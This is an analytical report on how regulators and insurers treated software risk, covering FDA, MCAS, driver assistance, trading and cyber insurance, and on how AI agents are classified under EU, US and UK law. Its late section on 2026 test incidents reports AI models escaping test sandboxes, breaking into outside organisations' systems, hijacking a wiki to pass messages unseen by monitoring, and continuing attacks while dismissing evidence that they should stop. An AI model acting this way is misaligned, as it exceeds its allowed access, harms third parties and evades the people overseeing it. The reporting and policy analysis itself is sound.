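Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks under rules that Lloyd's sets. In July 2019, Lloyd's ordered syndicates to end silent cover by stating in each policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses (Lloyd's, 2019). The rule applied to property policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, and was to extend to liability insurance and reinsurance in 2020 and 2021. Lloyd's defined cyber losses to include those from accidents, such as lost data, as well as attacks. The UK's insurance regulator had told insurers in January 2019 to plan how to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses.

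Syndicates could meet the requirement by including cyber losses or by excluding them, and the market's trade association soon published model wording for both. This made policies clearer, but some customers probably lost cover. In the earlier example, where a hacker makes a machine overheat and the factory burns down, an owner insured by a Lloyd's syndicate can now find out from the policy whether it covers or excludes the fire.

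The 2019 rule would not have prevented Merck's dispute, which concerned the war exclusion. Lloyd's addressed war exclusions in August 2022, in its requirements for separate cyber policies. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) connects insurers' new war exclusions with Merck's victory. Lloyd's instead cites the risk that governments could design attacks to disrupt other countries, causing many losses at once. The two explanations are compatible, since the trial court had shown that the old wording would not protect insurers from such losses.

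Insurers then wrote many versions of the new exclusion. Lloyd's' *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) sorts them into seven types.

| Type | Which state-backed attacks it excludes | Position for new policies from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | Allowed |
| 2 | Attacks in a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As type 2, but peacetime losses outside the impaired state stay covered | Allowed |
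| 4 | As type 3, but wartime losses outside the warring states also stay covered | Banned |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, with a different test of significant impairment | Allowed |
| 6 | Various, under temporary permission from Lloyd's | Ends when the permission expires |
| 7 | No clause, or one that breaks the 2022 requirements | Banned |

A syndicate can still insure cyberattacks in a conventional war, but only through clear and distinct wording, such as a separate product.

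The differences between the types would matter in another attack like NotPetya. If Merck had held a separate cyber policy, and a court had found that Russia launched the attack outside a war and significantly impaired Ukraine, a type 1 or type 2 clause would have excluded Merck's whole loss. A type 3 clause would have excluded only the loss in Ukraine. The court would first have had to decide who was responsible, which the New Jersey judges avoided, and much of the best evidence might have been secret.

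### What insurers asked of buyers

The earliest cyber insurers inspected their customers closely. AIG gave a 25% discount to those that passed an outside security audit, and one insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies in the business spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping customers avoid losses.

That scrutiny weakened as competitors arrived. Woods and Wolff describe a race to the bottom between 2007 and 2017, when many insurers relied on questionnaires and customers chose the insurers with the shortest forms and the fewest security requirements.

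Ransomware reversed the trend as criminals began attacking businesses of every size. The median loss ratio among the largest US cyber insurers rose from about 25% in 2018 to about 75% in 2021. Insurers raised prices sharply, and some refused to sell cover unless the customer used software that detects attacks on individual computers and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some also scanned customers' systems from the internet or obtained security data from their cloud providers, so they no longer depended entirely on what customers told them.

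It is not clear that these demands reduced losses. The median loss ratio fell to about 50% in 2022, but higher prices alone could have caused that. An insurer that collects $100 and pays $75 in claims has a loss ratio of 75%. If it raises its prices by half and its customers suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 50%. Woods and Wolff thought it too early to tell whether better security incentives had helped, since the war in Ukraine may also have disrupted ransomware gangs.

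An insurance technology firm scanned its customers' systems and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit. It reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. Warnings about specific, fixable faults could well have helped, but the figure covers only six months and has no comparison with similar firms that received no warnings. Another firm found that businesses using Google's email and office software had the fewest incidents, though those businesses may differ in other ways, such as having simpler systems.

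### Insurance as a substitute for regulation

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, argues in *Cyber insurance* (2026) that insurance raises awareness of cyber risk and improves security as well as paying for losses. The company sells this insurance, but there are good reasons to think it could be right. An insurer loses money when its customers are careless. It can refuse to cover a firm without multi-factor authentication and change its conditions at the next renewal without waiting for legislation. It also sees claims from many firms, whereas a regulator may depend on what victims choose to report.

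Cyber insurers relaxed their requirements for customers when competition was strong and tightened them after heavy losses, so the requirements were weakest just before the ransomware surge. The same conditions may be returning. US cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026 while loss ratios rose, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which sustained underpricing leads to losses, and insurers then raise prices and tighten their standards again.

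Insurers' interests also differ from the public's. Some insurers found that the cheapest response to a data breach was to involve a lawyer early, because lawsuits were the main expense. This protects the insurer and its customer but does little for the people whose records were stolen. Strict conditions are not always a sign of good oversight. Some security companies that guarantee their own products impose more onerous requirements than insurers do, which may improve security but also give the companies more grounds for refusing to pay.

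Insurers can reinforce an existing security rule, especially after a run of bad years, but they are a poor replacement for one because a firm can escape their conditions by choosing a less demanding insurer or not buying insurance.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Many firms do not buy cyber insurance. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* estimates the share of businesses of different sizes that have it.

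| Size of business | Share insured |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 5–10% |
| Small and medium-sized | 10–20% |
| Mid-market | 40–50% |
| Large | 60–70% |

Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts worldwide cyber insurance premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2025, and Swiss Re projects $16.4 billion for 2026. Munich Re expects about $28 billion by 2030. Premiums would have to grow about 14% a year from Swiss Re's 2026 figure to reach that, but Swiss Re projects growth of only about 4% for 2027.

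US cyber insurance premiums rose from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, mostly because one insurer moved existing business into the country, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). The loss ratio reached 53%. Reinsurance News reports that surplus lines insurers write close to two-thirds of this cover. These insurers specialise in unusual risks and are largely free of state controls on policy wording and price. Most US cyber insurance therefore still falls outside the system for ordinary commercial insurance, nearly thirty years after the first policies.

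Some losses remain uninsured even for firms that buy cover. Large US companies buy limits of about $120 million on average, and Swiss Re counts about ten losses a year above that amount. Most insurers refuse to cover stolen trade secrets. Lloyd's syndicates exclude at least some state-backed attacks.

Physical damage from a cyberattack can also go uninsured. A typical cyber policy covers only non-physical damage, according to Munich Re. If a hacker starts a fire in a factory, an owner with such a policy and a property policy that excludes cyber losses could have no insurance for the fire. Hunton's *AIG Launches Cyber BI and PD Policy* reports that AIG announced a policy that also covered injury and property damage from cyberattacks because, AIG said, traditional network security insurance was no longer enough.

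## What set off the changes and what oversight went with them

Insurers moved computer losses out of ordinary policies, while regulators mostly relaxed special rules. For driver assistance, regulators introduced a reporting order in 2021 and dropped part of it in 2025. Aviation has two rows below because the FAA treated autopilots very differently from MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the plane's nose down.

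| Case | Special scrutiny | Trigger | Who decided | Oversight lost | Replacement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram software | Premarket approval | No harm reports in ten years; likeness to class II software | FDA | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance with special controls | A company asked to skip clearance too; FDA refused |
| Clinical data and decision software | Device rules, unevenly enforced | Low expected risk; a clinician in charge; a 2016 law | FDA and Congress | Review, injury reports, any list of products | The clinician's own judgement | FDA eased its policy again in 2026 |
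| Autopilots | Terms settled model by model | Accidents from 1994 to 1996 | FAA | Case-by-case negotiation | One general standard | Makers had more to prove |
| MCAS | Issue papers or special conditions, never applied | Likeness to an older system | Boeing, to which the FAA delegated approval | FAA review of the final design | Checks by Boeing's staff | Two crashes, 346 deaths, a 2020 law |
| Driver assistance | Crash-reporting order | Reporting costs; a driver in charge | NHTSA | Reports of milder Level 2 crashes | None | New investigations |
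| Algorithmic trading | Trading curbs; rules proposed in 2015 | Spread of automation; firms' objections | NYSE, SEC and CFTC | The curbs; a planned register and access to code | Exchange controls on all electronic orders | The CFTC is studying trading by AI agents |
| Computer losses | Exclusions and separate policies | The year 2000, data breaches, court cases | Insurers, under state regulators | Silent cover | Cyber policies with security conditions | Most small firms have no cyber cover |

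These cases are better evidence of how errors stay hidden than of how often reclassification goes wrong. There are too few of them to show frequency, and people remember the 737 MAX and Knight Capital because of the losses. A fair test would sample from complete lists, such as the device types that FDA exempted from clearance in July 2017. Some changes did no visible harm, and in Rogers's study serious adverse events declined after moves to class I. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that makers had recalled 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices.

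### How strong the triggers were as evidence

A clean record is good evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed and reported the failures. Aviation comes close to this, since crashes are hard to miss and regulators know how many flights take place. The FDA's database of adverse events is much less reliable. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional. The database's categories (malfunction, injury and death) also fit poorly with typical AI faults, such as a program that performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data.

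In the data that Ren and colleagues collected, 22 of the 43 AI devices that makers recalled had no incident report in either the US database or the European safety notices that the team searched. Makers had recalled 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice (27%), against 22 of the 826 without one (2.7%). Reports were therefore informative when they existed, but anyone relying on their absence would have missed about half the recalled devices. The researchers matched records by maker and product name, so they may have overlooked some reports.

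A starker example is the 2021 plan to exempt 84 device types from clearance, which FDA withdrew. According to FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), its parent department had chosen 50 of the types because the database contained no reports of deaths involving them. For one of those types, the database contained 73 other reports, including 52 of injuries.

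The presence of a responsible human helped justify lighter treatment of software in medicine, aviation and cars, often without any test of whether that person would catch an error. The tests and observations that exist are discouraging, including those of Boeing's test pilot, the radiologists using mammogram software and the sleeping Tesla drivers. They are not a fair sample, though, because people look hardest at supervision where they suspect it fails.

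In 2026, the FDA relied on clinicians' review when it eased its policy on decision software, but refused to rely on it for image software. The decisions are compatible because a clinician can often check a recommendation more easily than a mark on a mammogram. Having a human in charge is therefore good evidence of safety only when that person can check the software's output in time.

Similarity to an older product can be better evidence if the two are alike in the ways that matter for safety. MCAS resembled the 737's existing speed trim system, but the danger came from how it differed.

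In medicine, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicate devices. Small declines in performance could also build up. Suppose reviewers accept a new program if it catches at least 98% as many cancers as its predicate. If the original catches 90% of cancers and each successor only just passes, the fifth successor catches 90% × 0.98⁵, or about 81%. Reviewers might notice the decline, but not if they compared each program only with the one before it.

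Arguments about a rule's cost leave out the harm it prevents. They are most persuasive when the rule requires information sooner than anyone uses it, as with NHTSA's one-day deadline for crash reports. Companies do not always want less regulation. Device makers questioned whether the 2021 exemptions would serve patients, and an imaging trade group defended 510(k) review, according to Mintz. Established companies may also benefit from rules that slow new rivals.

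A change in law may reflect evidence about risk, but it is not itself evidence, because Congress has the authority to decide that a benefit is worth an uncertain danger.

Institutions drew opposite conclusions from the software's widespread use. The NYSE and the CFTC decided against singling out trading programs, while the EU kept its special rules and insurers wrote exclusions into their policies. Widespread use is a good reason to replace a special rule with a general one, but it is weak evidence that the risk has shrunk. Software may also spread because users are paid more, not because it works well, as when radiologists adopted mammogram software after Medicare paid more for its use.

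### Written standards and labels

A reclassification depends on a label if changing the product's description, but not its engineering, would change which rules apply. By that test, the treatment of both MCAS and Tesla's FSD depended on labels. The FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if Boeing had presented it as a new function, and FSD would count as automated driving if Tesla told drivers they didn't need to supervise it. Labels can still be useful, since drivers can learn from the Level 2 label who is responsible for the car.

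The FAA wrote a general standard for autopilots that applies whatever the manufacturer calls its product. The FDA's special controls for mammogram software and the CFTC's principles for exchanges are also written standards, though weaker ones.

Outsiders can read even a weak standard and argue that a product falls short of it or that the standard is too lax. The commenter who asked FDA to require data after sale made the second argument. Nobody outside Boeing could have made either argument about MCAS, because the FAA had written nothing specific to it.

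### Which losses hid later errors

Losing evidence before sale matters less when that evidence was already thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for only half of the AI devices at the time of authorisation, and that only 2% of those studies involved randomised trials. Researchers can also recover some of the lost evidence later. For example, Lehman and colleagues could measure how mammogram software performed because cancer registries already existed for other purposes.

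Regulators have a harder time recovering from not knowing who runs a system or how much they use it. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a measure of use. For decision software outside the device rules, FDA has neither a count of failures nor a list of products. NHTSA counts crashes but lacks data on the miles driven. The CFTC knows what share of futures trading is automated but keeps no register of the firms responsible. In each case, the regulator might be unable to tell a doubling of the failure rate from a doubling in use.

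Losing incident data hides errors most directly. In 2024 NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility after four crash reports. If only a quarter of such crashes were reported, the agency would receive four reports after about 16 crashes on average. The 2025 change lowered the share of crashes reported by dropping milder Level 2 crashes from the reporting requirement.

Losing an independent reviewer also hides errors, because people inside the company may see a fault that nobody with the power to stop the product hears about. Boeing did not pass its staff's questions about the MCAS sensor to the FAA, so the FAA could not assess them, though it might have misjudged them. The loss of incident data and of independent review hid errors more than the other losses did.

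### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation can see a fault repeatedly and stop treating it as one. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she expected to find managers breaking rules, but found from the records that NASA had followed its own decision procedures. Engineers found problems with the seals after flights and tried to fix them. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to accept the risk, and each acceptance shifted the baseline for the next review. Vaughan writes, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, that engineers and managers could "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

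Knight Capital fits this account fairly well. After its loss in 2011, it fixed one fault but left its wider controls alone. Its staff had also become used to not reading automatic emails.

Other cases fit Vaughan's account of NASA badly. NASA's engineers had warning signs to explain away, whereas FDA had almost none for mammogram software. According to the 2018 Federal Register proposal, FDA had received only one adverse event report about the class III programs in their whole history. FDA treated the lack of reports as normal, which is a different mistake from growing used to bad news. Boeing's records from 2013 also show staff choosing a description of MCAS partly to limit certification and training, which is closer to the deliberate conduct that Vaughan expected to find at NASA but did not. And when Congress or an agency openly changes a rule, a company that follows the new rule is not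 deviating.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that societies can control a technology most easily before they know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The early history of mammogram software partly fits this dilemma, since the software was already in routine use when Lehman and colleagues published their results. But the dilemma doesn't explain why FDA then relaxed its rules, when it already had strict control and evidence about clinical performance was available.

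Control also did not always become difficult once products were in use. Tesla carried out a recall by sending its cars a software update, and insurers can change policy wording at renewal. Nor did use automatically bring knowledge of a product's effects. For a decision tool outside the device rules, the early lack of knowledge described in Collingridge's dilemma can last as long as the product.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation among the fields where the dilemma has proved less severe, because designers build in several layers of protection and a few competent organisations can monitor failures and spread the lessons. It expects more trouble where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is diffuse and hard to define. Driver assistance and decision software fit that description. The 737 MAX shows that aviation can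 lose its advantage if the FAA does not learn what manufacturers have changed.

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite Collingridge's dilemma tend to neglect his remedies, which include keeping options open and making a technology less sensitive to error. The A320's design made it less sensitive to error, since its mechanical rudder and trim gave pilots some control without the computers. Enforcement discretion keeps more options open than a statutory exclusion.

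### Insurance as regulation

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in an article for the Cato Institute that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Insurers profit when customers have fewer accidents after buying a policy, and they can compete by requiring cheap precautions and passing on the savings. They inspect sites, write safety codes and set prices according to risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that risk-based prices let each customer decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, whereas a regulator must usually require it of everybody or nobody.

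AIG's early discount for customers that passed a security audit fits this theory. But the theory also predicts that competition will reward insurers that demand useful precautions, whereas competition among cyber insurers weakened their requirements. One likely reason is that neither insurers nor customers knew which precautions reduced losses, so insurers couldn't measure the savings and pass them on.

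Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, which draws on interviews, observation and industry documents, is more critical. Talesh argues that cyber insurers' risk services make customers look responsible without improving their security much, and that regulators have come to defer to insurers' practices without evidence that they work. This may go too far for some conditions of coverage, such as multi-factor authentication, which blocks a known method of attack. But insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, so even a useful condition may only return the risk to its level without insurance.

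Both accounts leave out an important part of the insurance case. In the year 2000 dispute, state regulators regulated the insurers by limiting what they could exclude. When Merck claimed for its NotPetya losses, its insurers went to court over the meaning of "hostile or warlike", not over Merck's precautions.

### What brought scrutiny back

Regulators and insurers usually renewed their scrutiny after losses, and how many losses it took depended on how visible they were. A single market crash, in October 1987, led to curbs on program trading within six months. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. NHTSA issued its reporting order for driver assistance five years after the 2016 Florida death, following a series of further crashes. The FAA adopted its autopilot standard twelve years after the Nagoya accident. Cyber insurers tightened their demands after a surge in ransomware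 claims.

Missed cancers never had this effect, because no one can trace a particular one to the software.

Renewed scrutiny did not always last. The CFTC proposed its trading rules three years after Knight's loss and withdrew them in 2020. NHTSA trimmed its reporting order four years after issuing it.

The 2021 plan to exempt 84 device types, including a ventilator for use at home, is the clearest example of scrutiny returning before any harm occurred. The plan lasted three months. According to FDA, its own staff identified the flaws, and dozens of inquiries and comments pointed to possible errors. Staff and commenters could check the plan against the criteria for exemptions that FDA had published in 1998, which the plan had ignored. A new administration had also taken office in the meantime, and that may have mattered as much as the criteria.

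## How regulators classify AI agents

Neither the EU nor the United States licenses AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by acting in other software or the world and choose many of the steps themselves. As of December 2026, regulators mostly classify an agent by the job it does, so the same agent faces different rules when it ranks job applicants than when it summarises meetings. Some special scrutiny exists, mainly of the most advanced models that agents run on and the companies that develop them.

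### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, though the Commission's thinking on agents is still preliminary.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains. It bans systems of unacceptable risk, places extensive duties on high-risk ones, requires limited-risk ones to be transparent, and leaves the rest alone. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring credit and deciding which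 emergency patients to treat first. The intended purpose is the use that the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, specifies in its documentation and other materials.

This definition suits software with one job. A general-purpose agent could do much of what is on the list, though its provider may never have mentioned any of it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including contracts and terms of service. The passage quoted in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026) also covers advertising, so a provider could not avoid the classification by excluding hiring in its terms while promoting that use on its website.

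The Act refers to the use the provider intends, so a company that sells its agent as fit for anything would find it hard to argue that its users define the purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets this out as one argument for a lighter reading, because users decide what to do with tools such as ChatGPT.

Under the draft, a provider can still take an agent out of the high-risk class by rewriting its documentation, without changing its engineering. The treatment of MCAS and Tesla's FSD had the same weakness. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it is unsettled whether authorities may consider how people actually use an agent, rather than only its stated purpose.

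Customers can also take on a provider's duties. If a provider excludes hiring from its agent's permitted uses and a customer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the Act treats the customer as the provider of a high-risk system. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the similar example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, splitting the work between several agents would not avoid the high-risk classification, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

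For now the high-risk label has little effect, because the EU has postponed the duties that come with it, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Regulators and companies also have problems to solve before then. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act for assuming that agents are easy to stop, when real control would need automatic logging and ways to detect unusual behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

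The special scrutiny already in force applies to models. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it once they know a model will count as one of the most advanced. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it belongs in this group, so the abilities that make a model useful as an agent can also bring it under special scrutiny. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

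In liability law, by contrast, the EU has made software an ordinary product. This adds to the duties of software makers, as routine treatment did for makers of autopilots. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The directive also covers damage to private property and the destruction of private data, but not purely financial losses. The maker can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely.

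### Standards and state laws in the United States

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, launched a programme on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. The programme does not bind companies. The law firm Pillsbury expects such standards to influence government purchasing and the supervision of banks and other institutions, so companies could have to follow a voluntary standard in practice even if no agency adopts it as a rule.

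California has gone further with a law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. These are mostly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, so developers may not have to report a model that breaks into a company without hurting anyone.

Under another California law, also in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law does not require state inspections, but it gives companies a reason to keep their agents under control.

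### One agent with three jobs

Suppose a medical practice uses a single agent to write appointment letters, suggest treatments to the doctors, and trade futures with the practice's savings.

| Job | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Writing appointment letters | No high-risk duties if the provider has excluded high-risk uses | Administrative support, outside the device rules |
| Suggesting a treatment | Normally a medical device, with high-risk duties from August 2028 | Depends on FDA's four conditions for decision software |
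| Placing futures orders | Algorithmic trading rules for the investment firm that runs it; not high-risk under the AI Act | The exchange's checks on all electronic orders |

A small change in what an agent does can change which rules apply. If an agent that handles appointments also chatted with patients about them, EU rules would require its provider to make clear that they were dealing with an AI. If an agent that suggests prescriptions to a doctor sent them to the pharmacy instead, it would be a medical device in the United States, because no clinician could review its advice first. If an agent that trades futures traded shares instead, the SEC's market access rule would apply to the broker.

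Every rule in the table depends on what the agent is used for. By contrast, the EU's duties for developers of advanced models and California's frontier law depend on the model, so they stay the same whichever job the agent does. Liability depends on the kind of harm. A patient injured by a bad treatment suggestion might have a claim under the Product Liability Directive, but the practice would have none for its trading losses.

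Classification by use works best when a person fixes the use in advance, but an agent can change its use without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a medical practice tells its agent to chase up overdue appointments. The agent reads the records, finds a prescription that looks too strong, and adds advice about the dose to a patient's letter. The patient has now received treatment advice from software that nobody tested for that purpose, although the provider never intended a medical use and the practice never requested one. Technical limits, such as letting the agent see appointment times but not prescriptions, would prevent this more reliably than documents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

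British regulators also classify agents by activity and have noticed the same problem. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to moving money, arranging loans or making investments. Some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come to need it as they evolve.

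The FCA belongs to the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes how existing law applies to personal agents. In a later letter to ministers, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms that bring such agents to market. Regulators can only act on a product's changing use if they hear about it, and the DRCF complains in the letter that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

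### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, four leading AI developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. The table draws on company statements, a news report on the wiki incident, and Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Disclosed | Developer | What its models did |
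|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Escaped an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | Anthropic | Took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute |
| 5 August | Meta | Hacked another company |
| 5 September | OpenAI | Took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages |
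| 9 September | Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in January, a fourth case in its own tests |
| 18 September | Google | Hacked three companies in May |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June |

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

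Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Another model identified its target as a real company and continued attacking, while a third stopped once it identified its target as real.

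Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it revised that view in September. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that would have required them to stop. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had goals of their own.

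A lack of complaints would have been poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong, as with missed cancers on mammograms. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the activity on the German wiki, and outside researchers discovered it.

### How governments responded

In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the Commission's AI Office, and later reported the hijacking of a German wiki. The law covered these incidents only partly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that an EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for other serious harm. Neither category clearly fits a model that misbehaves without causing measurable damage. The reporting duties also begin only when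 a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Commission has also begun to use its new powers. In September it requested information from some developers of the most advanced models about security and the access they give outside testers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes such requests as the mildest of three powers that the law lets the Commission use in sequence.

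US authorities started with general laws. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). It is unclear whether existing law makes anyone liable. Johnson (2026) describes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* a debate over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which targets intentional break-ins. A developer whose model escapes from a test did not intend one. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows the need for better duties to share information.

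The White House has relied on voluntary measures. In August it finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). In September six companies signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Outside auditors are more independent than the Boeing staff who certified the company's aircraft, but the AI companies will still choose their own auditors.

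Congress is considering several AI bills but has passed none. One, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

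Three proposals current in December would leave stronger state laws in place. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In the journalists' view, this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Because these proposals concern advanced models, they might not cover an agent built on a less capable one.

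### The case for ordinary treatment

The best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary technology is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They argue that new methods may appear quickly, but products take longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators would therefore have time to learn from early uses.

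They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. People decide how much power to grant, and they can limit it with familiar methods such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. A system that badly misunderstood instructions would usually fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. Licensing models could leave a few companies in control and make society depend on them never failing.

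This approach avoids a strict licence for the practice's agent as a whole, which would burden its appointment letters along with its treatment advice. It also draws on existing expertise, since doctors and medical regulators know more about unsafe treatments than a general AI regulator would, and exchanges know more about faulty trading orders.

The 2026 incidents also partly support this view. Critics quoted by Ortutay blame them on company security lapses that familiar precautions could have prevented. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and it found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents.

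These models harmed outsiders while developers were still testing them, and some were never released. The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that harm comes after people start using a product. During testing there was no customer or intended use for sector rules to govern. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses behind closed doors. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, finds deep flaws in AI companies' security and in the regulatory structures that oversee those companies.

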